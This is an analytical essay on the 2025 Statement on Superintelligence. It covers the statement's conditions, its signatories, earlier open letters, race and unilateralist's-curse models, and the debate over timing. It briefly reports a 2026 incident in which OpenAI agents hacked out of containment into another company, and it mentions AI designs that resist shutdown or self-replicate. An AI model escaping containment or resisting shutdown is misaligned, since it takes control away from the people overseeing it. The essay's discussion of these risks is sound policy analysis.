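# Whether to build superintelligence as an explicit collective decision

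## What did the October 2025 statement ask for?

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a thirty-word open letter published on 22 October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. The letter was organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that has campaigned since 2014 on large-scale risks from technology.

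Many leading AI companies have said they intend to build superintelligence within about a decade. SpaceDaily reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an audience in September 2025 that it could arrive within five years. So far, those companies and their investors have decided whether to try. The signatories think humanity should make that choice openly and in advance, and that no one should try until both conditions hold.

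### The basic terms

Superintelligence means AI that outperforms people at nearly everything that takes thought, including research and strategy. A chess program that beats every human is not superintelligent, because it can do nothing else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word with his 2014 book of that name. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, meaning AI that performs about as well as humans across cognitive tasks. Researchers usually expect AGI to come before superintelligence, but people use the terms loosely. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute described AGI as competitive with humanity's best at almost any task, which is much closer to superintelligence.

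Companies hope to develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, into AGI. To make one, a developer links tens of thousands of specialised chips in data centres, sets up a network of adjustable numbers called parameters, and feeds it trillions of words of text and other data. At each step the network predicts what comes next, and the software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. Further rounds of training reward the model for answers that people prefer, or for work that passes a check, such as code that runs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, which engineers count in FLOP. A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies six by the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion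 tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Algorithms are the network's design and the training methods. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute.

Developers don't write an AI model's behaviour line by line, and they can't simply read its parameters to find out what it will do. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Mary-Anne Williams, a professor at UNSW Sydney who signed the statement, gave an example of misalignment in Asia Times, where she wrote that an agent told to end climate change might decide to eliminate humans because they emit greenhouse gases. Her point was that a highly competent system can be dangerous without malice if its goal differs slightly from the one its makers had in mind.

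Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little or no human input. The New Indian Express wrote in *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide* in September 2026 that no such system existed yet. It also reported that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thought progress had sped up partly because AI systems were increasingly able to help build their successors. If AI systems took over the research, the step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, and a public that had planned to decide after AGI whether to build superintelligence could have little time to do so.

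### The sentence, phrase by phrase

The signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They say it should not be lifted before two conditions hold. The first is a "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and the second is "strong public buy-in".

Unlike a voluntary halt, a prohibition binds people who never agreed to it, which implies one or more governments behind it, although the statement names none. The headline of *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (Nolan, 2025) said the signatories were calling on AI labs to stop, a natural reading, though the text doesn't spell it out. The prohibition is also narrow. The letter's preamble begins with the health and prosperity that AI tools may bring. The launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for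 a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which the institute's site now dates to March 2026, said the signatories wanted controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education, rather than a slowdown of AI development.

This is why campaigners for a prohibition do not see pacing as a milder version of their demand. Pacing means deliberately slowing AI development, or making each step wait for safeguards, while leaving the end point open. When the heads of several AI companies endorsed it in September 2026, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, objected in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that a slower path to superintelligence does nothing about the danger at the end of it. That is too strong if the extra time produces better safety methods. But it does identify the disagreement, which is that someone who favours pacing can still intend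 to build superintelligence without asking anyone's permission.

The word "development" covers making a system as well as releasing it. News reports made the proposed ban sound narrower or broader than that. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described a ban until the technology "can be deployed safely", which would leave companies free to build it without releasing it. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) described a ban on research that could lead to superintelligence, which might include much of present-day computer science. The signatories have a reason to go further than banning deployment, since a sufficiently capable system could do harm before anyone put it on sale. Miotti's example was the swarm of OpenAI agents that hacked its way out of containment and into another company in the summer of 2026,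 an incident that a rule about what OpenAI may sell would not have covered.

The phrase "not lifted before" sets no end date, so the prohibition would stay in place by default and could end only if someone met the two conditions. Read strictly, the phrase makes the conditions necessary for ending the ban but doesn't require anyone to end it once they are met. Most readers, including signatories, assume that meeting the conditions would also be sufficient to end the ban. The usual description of the proposal as a conditional prohibition, meaning a ban that ends when stated conditions are met, follows that reading.

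The Statement would shift the burden of proof from critics to developers. Without a law against it, a company may train any model it likes, and a critic who wants it to stop has to show that the model is dangerous. Under the Statement, anyone who wants to build superintelligence would first have to convince both scientists and the public, and the prohibition would stay in place while experts remained divided. Drug regulation is somewhat similar, since a manufacturer has to show that a drug is safe before selling it. The prohibition is stricter, though, because a drug company may make its drug and run trials with it, while a developer could not build the system whose safety is in question. Evidence of safety would have to come from theory and from weaker systems.

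"Will be done" is a stricter condition than "can be done." Scientists might agree that a patient, well-funded project could build superintelligence safely, but still expect the actual builders to cut corners because they are in a hurry and competing with one another. The condition would then fail, because it concerns what the builders will actually do.

The statement's phrase "safely and controllably" sets two separate requirements. A system that treated everyone well but that nobody could overrule might be safe without being controllable. A system that obeyed its owner perfectly would be controllable, but it would not be safe if its owner were a would-be dictator. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and one of the best-known signatories, had both failures in mind when he said in the press release that AI must be incapable of harming people "whether through misalignment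 or malicious use".

Finally, the statement joins the two conditions with "and", so either scientists' doubts about safety or public opposition would be enough to block superintelligence. The public may object for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the loss of work or of human dignity, both of which the preamble lists among the concerns.

### Is it a ban?

The signatories disagree about what to call the statement. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, wrote in a comment for the launch, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers think has a significant chance of causing human extinction. Williams read the thirty-word statement as an "unequivocal call for a global ban" and contrasted it with a temporary pause. The blogger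 Zvi Mowshowitz, who also signed, titled his commentary *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

Russell has a point about form. The proposal sets conditions for lifting the prohibition but no date, which makes it closer to a licensing requirement than to a moratorium, which usually has an end date, or a ban, which usually has no provision for being lifted. But his summary covers only the first condition, adequate safety measures. Under the Statement, the prohibition would remain if the public still said no. On both Russell's reading and Williams's, a company that wants to start developing superintelligence tomorrow would not be allowed to.

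The difference between them is in what happens afterwards, which the coalition disagrees about. Bengio spoke of what people must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which implies that development could one day go ahead. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would by definition be a power nobody could understand or control. If he is right, the first condition can never be met and the prohibition is in effect permanent. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous, and evidence of safety would not answer the first two objections. The conditional wording let all of these people sign the same statement, but it probably also means that the coalition would break up if the conditions ever came close to being met.

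### Who signed, and why a list of names

The breadth of the list drew most of the attention. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) with Bengio and later won a Nobel Prize in physics, signed alongside Bengio and Russell. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson also signed. Signatories from American politics included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Others were Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; former Irish president Mary Robinson; Prince Harry and Meghan; and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI. By the end of October, the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* listed eight Nobel laureates, seven former members of Congress, and researchers employed at OpenAI, Anthropic,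 Google DeepMind and Meta.

The institute does not name the heads of those companies among the notable signatories. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and then the institute's president, said he had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers but had not expected them to sign. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, he sympathised with them because each felt irresistible pressure not to let a rival get ahead.

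The count of signatures rose very quickly and then nearly stopped:

- On 22 October 2025, the day of release, CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern* reported more than 700.
- The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, another early report, gave more than 1,000.
- By the evening of 22 October the institute claimed more than 15,000 in a post on X.
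- Later in October a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, put the figure at over 50,000.
- By the end of October the institute's own newsletter had about 65,000 ("over" in the headline, "almost" in the text).
- On 26 July 2026 the Statement's page showed 71,390, of which 5,000 came from a parallel petition by Ekō, a campaigning group.

Other pages on the Future of Life Institute's website, in copies from June and August 2026, list a higher count of 134,015 signatures for the Statement. The institute says that it filters published signatures for spam and duplicates and has a staff member review them, so the higher count may include some unchecked signatures, but this is a guess. The lower figure is safer to use. Neither figure measures how many scientists agree with the demand, since people who sign a petition select themselves and nobody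 counts those who read it and declined.

In the preamble, the Future of Life Institute says it aims to create "common knowledge" that more and more experts and well-known people oppose racing to build superintelligence. A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else does too. An engineer or a senator who privately thinks the race is reckless may keep quiet for fear of being alone, and a public list of names removes that reason for silence. Tegmark said more bluntly that he wanted to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government stepped in.

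### The two letters of 2023

Two open letters preceded the October 2025 statement. One of them, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols that outside auditors could enforce. The letter received 31,810 signatures.

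The 2023 pause letter was more concrete than the 2025 Statement. When critics said that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the institute answered in its FAQs that training compute was a good proxy for a model's power and that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. A regulator could begin to work with such a threshold. But no major AI company paused, and Elon Musk, the most prominent signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time.

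The 2023 text already contained rough versions of both 2025 conditions. Its signatories argued that developers should build powerful AI only once there was well-justified confidence that its risks were manageable, and that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". They gave these as reasons for a short pause, whereas the 2025 statement made them conditions for lifting a prohibition.

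The other letter came on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and executives from Microsoft and Google signed it. The stated aim was again to create common knowledge. The 2025 statement closely echoes the wording of the 2023 preamble, which AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter* reproduced.

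| | What it demanded | Of whom | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | A stop to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs, with governments to step in if the labs did not act | At least six months |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction | Nobody in particular | No end point |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence | Nobody by name | Until there is broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in |

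Company leaders could sign the Statement on AI Risk and go on building, because signing committed them only to the view that the danger was grave. Signers of the October 2025 statement can't take that position, because they accept that developers should not build superintelligence on their own judgement, however worried or careful they are.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The two conditions reappeared five months later in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a longer document with 33 principles under five headings. A coalition of faith groups, trade unions, and conservative and progressive organisations drafted it in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Hardin (2026) announced it on 4 March 2026 in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*. Backers included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian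 Leaders. Bannon, Rice, Bengio and Russell, who were on the 2025 list, also backed it.

One principle, called "No Superintelligence Race", repeats the 2025 demand with two changes. First, scientists must agree that the work "can be done" safely and controllably, rather than that it "will be done" that way, as in the Statement. Taken literally, this is a weaker test, because it requires only that a safe method exists, not that the builders will follow it. Second, development is prohibited "until" the conditions hold, which suggests more strongly than the Statement's "not lifted before" that the ban then ends. The drafters may have intended neither change, but a court or regulator would have to take both seriously.

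The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* goes further than the Statement in other respects. It would ban AI designs that can autonomously improve themselves, replicate themselves or resist shutdown, with no condition for lifting the ban. Many researchers expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, so this would block the most likely route even after the public and scientists had agreed to build it. Another principle requires democratic support for decisions about AI's role in transforming work and society, and rules out "unilateral corporate or government decree". This extends public buy-in from superintelligence to a whole class of decisions. The Declaration's signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles, so their endorsements carry less weight than they might.

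Limits on self-improvement have since become a separate demand. On 28 September 2026 the institute's director of policy called for immediate limits in response to a joint statement by heads of state on the control of frontier models. The title of Brakel (2026), *We must pressure AI companies*, directs the demand at the companies themselves, as the 2023 letter did.

### What the sentence leaves open

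Critics seized on the lack of detail within days. As the Center for AI Safety's newsletter recounted, the policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that the signatories had not said how a moratorium would work and that putting one into practice would be very difficult. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus is a tool for getting people to work out the specifics. Both can be right. A thirty-word sentence is a poor statute, and a draft statute would have attracted far fewer than 70,000 people. But a prohibition cannot operate until somebody settles at least these matters:

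- **Who judges the conditions.** The sentence has no panel, vote or court in it, and no figure for how broad "broad" is or how strong "strong" is.
- **Whose public counts.** The institute published a poll of Americans with the letter, but superintelligence would affect people everywhere, and the text does not specify a country.
- **Where superintelligence begins.** In the preamble it is AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In the press release it need only outperform all humans at "most" of them. A system could cross the lower line years before the higher one, and neither definition comes with a test.
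- **Who enforces the rule, and against whom.** The signatories name no state, treaty, agency or penalty, and do not say what should happen if one country adopts the prohibition and another refuses.

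## Why should the choice be made collectively rather than by the companies building it?

The executives and directors of a few companies now decide whether to try to build superintelligence. A nonprofit foundation oversees OpenAI's board and a trust elects some of Anthropic's directors, but the public doesn't choose the members of either body. The companies' investors expect a return on very large sums. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) judged that the front-runner was a few months ahead and that intense competition was driving the investment choices that set the pace. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, also give a political reason for hurrying. Both have argued that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries building AGI before authoritarian ones (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025, *Against racing to AGI*).

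Existing law regulates how companies build AI but doesn't address whether they should build superintelligence. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a 2025 California law requires them to publish their safety plans. A company can meet these requirements without showing that anyone outside it wants superintelligence.

Critics of leaving this choice to the companies make three main arguments, which concern people's right to refuse a risk, the incentives of competing developers, and the mistakes that well-meaning developers can make. Someone could accept one of these arguments and reject the others.

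### Consent

The argument from consent runs as follows:

1. Building superintelligence would expose everyone to some risk of death, or of losing control over their own future.
2. Nobody may expose other people to a grave risk without their consent.
3. Most people have not consented, and they have no way to opt out.
4. So a company may not build superintelligence on its own authority.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can't easily deny the first premise, since they signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk. Experts disagree widely about the size of the risk, but the argument only needs it to be more than negligible.

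The second premise is too strong. Drivers expose pedestrians to some risk of death without asking them, and airlines do the same to people who live under flight paths. A defender of the premise can reply that these risks are tolerable because nearly everyone benefits from transport, legislatures set the rules, and an injured person can sue. None of these conditions clearly holds for superintelligence. The benefits may not reach everyone, no legislature has approved the risk, and nobody could compensate the victims of an extinction. In the essay *The perpetual technological cage*, a signatory of the October 2025 statement writes that they signed because, without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks but not the benefits.

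The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a blanket prohibition, so he asks instead for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population". That is more workable, but it no longer rests on each person's consent. A majority of the patients on a ward can't consent to surgery on behalf of the rest, and a majority of humanity that voted for superintelligence would still expose the minority to a risk it had refused. His standard is closer to political authority, where people accept some decisions they voted against because they had a say in them. It rules out a decision by the companies alone, but it doesn't remove the minority's complaint.

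### The race

A company's leaders may care a great deal about safety and still take too few precautions, because a careful company can lose to a careless one. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this idea into a small mathematical model:

1. A number of teams, n, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ (the Greek letter mu).
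2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s.
3. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. With probability s the project succeeds, and otherwise it causes a disaster.
4. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

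In a Nash equilibrium, each team does what is best for itself, given what the others do. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, every team chooses the same s and wins with probability 1/n. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. Trimming stops helping when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, the teams choose total safety.

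With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both chose total safety, there would be no disaster, and each would still win half the time because equal precautions cancel out. Each team's expected payoff would double, from 1/4 to 1/2. Neither team can achieve this alone, because a team that chose total safety while its rival stayed at 1/2 would win only one time in eight.

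Precautions slow a developer down, and each developer would rather win than see a rival win, so each takes fewer precautions than they would choose if they decided together. No developer can fix this by being more careful on its own, so they need a rule that binds all of them.

Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. Putting μ = 2 and e = 1 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

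| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually means more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

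More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. Once capabilities are public, the leader can see a rival close behind and cuts its precautions to stay ahead. When enmity is low and capability matters little, public knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability, but ignorance is still safest. So a law that only required companies to publish their progress might speed up the race. Armstrong and colleagues add, however, that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust one another enough to reach an agreement.

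The model's weakest assumption is that safety always slows development. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, objected that teams need some kinds of safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. This is true of ordinary reliability, which customers notice and pay for, but less true of protection against a rare catastrophe or a system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to do otherwise. A hurried company is likely to skip those precautions.

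The model also leaves out the public. Armstrong and colleagues discuss merging teams, building trust and agreeing on common aims as remedies, all of which developers could do privately. The race is therefore a good reason for developers to share a rule, but a cartel of AI companies could in principle set one. The consent argument is needed to explain why everyone else should have a say in the rule.

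### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose there is no race and every developer wants only what is best for the world. Someone might still build superintelligence when it was a bad idea. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why:

1. Several actors are each able to go ahead without the others' permission.
2. Each makes an honest but fallible estimate of whether going ahead would be good.
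3. It takes only one favourable estimate for the thing to happen.
4. So if going ahead is a mistake, the chance that somebody makes it rises with the number of actors.

When each developer can decide alone whether to build superintelligence, the one most likely to proceed is the one who most overestimates its safety, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. If each of N actors has a probability p of wrongly judging the project good, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten developers who each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging superintelligence safe, the chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

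That figure depends heavily on the developers judging independently. If all ten relied on the same evidence and always reached the same verdict, the chance would fall back to 10%. If they reached the same verdict that way half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 38%. Real AI companies read the same papers, hire from one another and use similar methods, so ten of them probably count for fewer than ten independent judges. Correlation makes a lone mistake less likely but a shared one more likely, and consulting the other companies gives little protection against an error they have all made. Shared optimism would also raise the 10% itself. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) notes that with enough optimism bias even a single actor is likely to go ahead wrongly, though it treats this as a separate problem from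 the curse.

Several remedies would remove the bias towards action, and most of them don't involve the public. Developers could pool their evidence or vote. They could even let the tallest among them decide, because then only one person's estimate would count. Bostrom and colleagues mention that rule to illustrate the logic and don't recommend it.

An actor who understands the curse could also correct for it on its own, by asking how good the project would look if everyone else had judged it bad. In one of the paper's examples, two actors should each proceed only if their estimate of the project's value is above 0.54 rather than above zero, and four actors only if it is above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post about the paper, argues that actors who learn from what the others do are less subject to the curse. Learning from others works best when they are visibly holding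 back. AI companies mostly see one another pressing ahead, which is weak evidence of safety if they are all doing so because of the race.

The best argument for giving people outside the companies a vote is that a vote among the companies alone would be skewed towards building superintelligence. Bostrom and colleagues note that some actors could have become able to undertake a project but chose not to because they thought it was a bad idea, so a vote among those who remain is skewed in its favour. This applies to AI, where a researcher who thinks superintelligence is too dangerous is unlikely to found a company to build it. Bostrom and colleagues also imagine three actors, two of whom favour a project that almost all of the millions of people it affects oppose. A two-to-one vote would solve the unilateralist's curse in the narrow sense, but it would hardly settle whether the project was acceptable.

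### What delay might cost

The main argument against waiting to build superintelligence is that people die in the meantime. Bostrom says disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day, or about 62 million a year. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might prevent most of those deaths. He compares launching one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

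His simplest model includes only people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, average remaining life would be about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everybody. Launching at once, rather than never, raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x must be below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the average life, the cut-off would be 33%.

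Launching now or never is a false choice, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait. Safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year, while one person in forty dies of other causes. Waiting is worthwhile until a further year of research saves fewer people than a further year of ordinary deaths costs. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best delays:

| Risk if launched now | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
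|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.8 months |
| 20% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

These delays are short because the risk is still very high at the model's recommended launch time. Working through its formula for the 10% column shows that this time comes as soon as the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 19%, whether it began at 20%, 50% or 80%.

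If Bostrom assumes that people care less about the distant future (a discount rate of 3% a year), the 9.4 years becomes 11.3. In a more detailed version, he assumes that safety research speeds up sharply once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. The best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is then often to reach AGI quickly and pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

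That advice conflicts with a prohibition on development, which would prevent anyone from building the system that researchers would learn the most from. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they describe a similar argument against their position. Alignment research may depend on having more capable AI to study and use, in which case slowing AI development would also slow alignment research. This objection is serious, but its weakness is that companies would have to pause just when the prize was within reach and their rivals were closest, which is when the race model predicts that they will cut corners.

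A more basic reply is that Bostrom's model counts only people alive today. He acknowledges that his own earlier work found that even very long delays can be worthwhile once future generations are included. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of deploying AGI against the other dangers humanity faces in the meantime. It finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. By Bostrom's figures, an average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying in the next year, whereas the chance that humanity dies out in that year from something other than AI is presumably far smaller. Humanity can therefore wait much longer than any of its members, and an ageing chief executive who chose rationally for himself would launch too early for the species.

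The prohibition's supporters can also question whether the medical benefits need superintelligence. They want work on AI tools for curing diseases to continue, and if such tools greatly reduced deaths from ageing, fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom accepts that good anti-ageing treatments could make the best launch date considerably later, but he doubts that AI short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because new medicines must go through long trials and then reach billions of people.

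In the surgery analogy, a surgeon would ask the patient first, but Haggstrom complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He adds that most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom does recognise that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch than the young and comfortable. But this means that billions of patients with different prospects face a single operation, and they can't settle whether to have it by calculating average life expectancy. Bostrom says that his analysis does not imply any particular policy. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reply that appears to be his adds that the focus on existing people is not the view he would endorse all things considered.

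Two people could agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about what to do. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and expects 1,400-year lives will find every year of delay appalling. Someone who puts it at 50% should favour waiting even in Bostrom's model, provided that research is reducing the risk fast enough. Someone who thinks nobody may gamble with other people's lives will not accept that a good average outcome justifies the risk. But they have to explain why patients who would have taken the gamble, and who die waiting, have no similar complaint. The usual answer is that imposing a new danger on someone is worse than failing to rescue them. Many people believe this, but strict consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, do not.

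### Who would hold the power to refuse

Taking the decision away from companies means giving it to someone else, which has its own risks. Bostrom worries that enforcing a pause would require a strong control apparatus, which could make the future more totalitarian. If governments exempted national security, the most advanced work would move to the military, with less transparency and a greater risk that someone uses AI to stage a coup. Incumbent companies might also benefit, because a rule that stopped everyone at a certain level of capability would protect those that had already reached it, and large firms can usually afford licences and lawyers more easily than new ones.

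The curse argument has a similar flaw. Bostrom and colleagues observed in their 2013 version that a norm against acting alone helps groups that are already powerful stay together. Their example was a cartel of mafia bosses, which any one of them could wreck by leaving. Society is better off if the bosses find it hard to cooperate. An agreement among a few governments or AI companies to decide for everyone could look like that cartel to outsiders.

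The best reply is that power over AI is already concentrated, and that superintelligence could concentrate it much further. One of the catastrophic risks Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list is that a group keeps control of its AGI and uses it for world domination. A regulator that can forbid superintelligence but can't build it has fairly limited power by comparison. This reply works only if the prohibition also binds the governments that enforce it. Bostrom grants that an international ban with effective verification and no military exemption might avoid some of the danger of militarisation and coups, though he thinks it would increase the danger of a ban that never ends. The dispute is about whether people have more to fear from the institution that stops superintelligence or from whoever builds it first, and the answer depends heavily on how the institution works.

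### Wrong refusals

A collective can also forbid something good. If ten governments each had a veto, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe superintelligence unsafe, the chance that at least one would block it would again be about 65%. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and give the example of treaties that every signatory must ratify. The October 2025 statement contains two vetoes, one for scientists and one for the public. If each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly blocking a good project, the project would be blocked 19% of the time.

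History offers some support for acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that their principle would have done more good than harm in the past, since much progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries tried to stop them. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he should not. One response goes further in its title, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. Bostrom and colleagues suggest, however, that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Thomas Austin, for example, released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm, and they overran large parts of the country's farmland.

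A simpler defence of collective choice is that people can reverse a mistaken refusal later but can't undo extinction. I think this is right for a five-year wait but less convincing for a prohibition without an end date. As Bostrom points out, a group may answer "not today" every time the question comes up, because the drawbacks of going ahead are immediate and the benefits are distant. The refusal is also irreversible for anyone who dies in the meantime. The strength of the defence depends on whether the group would change its mind when the evidence changed.

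### If superintelligence is not coming

Some sceptics think nobody actually faces this decision. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt and adapt to new technology. They also doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea, because they don't see intelligence as a single scale on which a machine could rise far above people. They think safety depends on how much power people give a system, and that people can keep limiting that power as they do with other machines and institutions. They oppose policies that would restrict powerful AI to a few approved groups, and prefer to make society better at withstanding accidents and misuse.

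Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long made a different objection, that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, today's companies may be spending their money on the wrong method, but somebody could still find the right one. LeCun himself has long expected machines to surpass people eventually, so on his view the decision comes later.

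A ban on superintelligence could do harm even if superintelligence is impossible. Governments would have to enforce the ban against real companies, and if regulators couldn't say what superintelligence was, they might forbid useful systems that only resembled it. But the sceptics could be wrong. The companies say they are trying to build superintelligence, and a public that waited for proof that it was possible might get that proof only when the system was finished. This is a good reason to decide in advance who may approve building it, but a weaker reason to ban it now. How much weaker depends on how likely superintelligence is and how many ordinary AI systems the ban would catch.

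## What would count as broad scientific consensus?

The 2025 Statement requires "broad scientific consensus," which could mean that a large share of experts give the same answer to a survey. It could also mean a formal finding by an appointed body that has examined the evidence, or a technical demonstration, such as a proof or a long series of successful tests, that experts accept after checking it. Each version gives different people the power to keep the prohibition in place.

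| What consensus means | Who counts as an expert | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Most experts agree | Whoever the pollster invites, usually researchers with recent publications | Any minority larger than the rule allows |
| An appointed body issues a finding | The people whom governments or scientific academies appoint | A single member, if the body needs unanimity, or a government that picks sceptical members |
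| Experts accept a demonstration | Anyone able to check it, including safety engineers from outside AI | One reviewer who finds a real flaw, or a developer that withholds access |

A developer could pass one of these tests and fail another. A panel might approve a demonstration that most AI researchers had never read, or most researchers might become confident without any demonstration.

### Where expert opinion stands

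AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. In the October 2023 round, 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the question in full. AI Impacts published the results of the latest round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026, but it collected the answers in December 2024, before the incidents of summer 2026. The figures for that round come from the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

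| | 2023 round | 2024 round |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the sample | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | About 15% | 10% |
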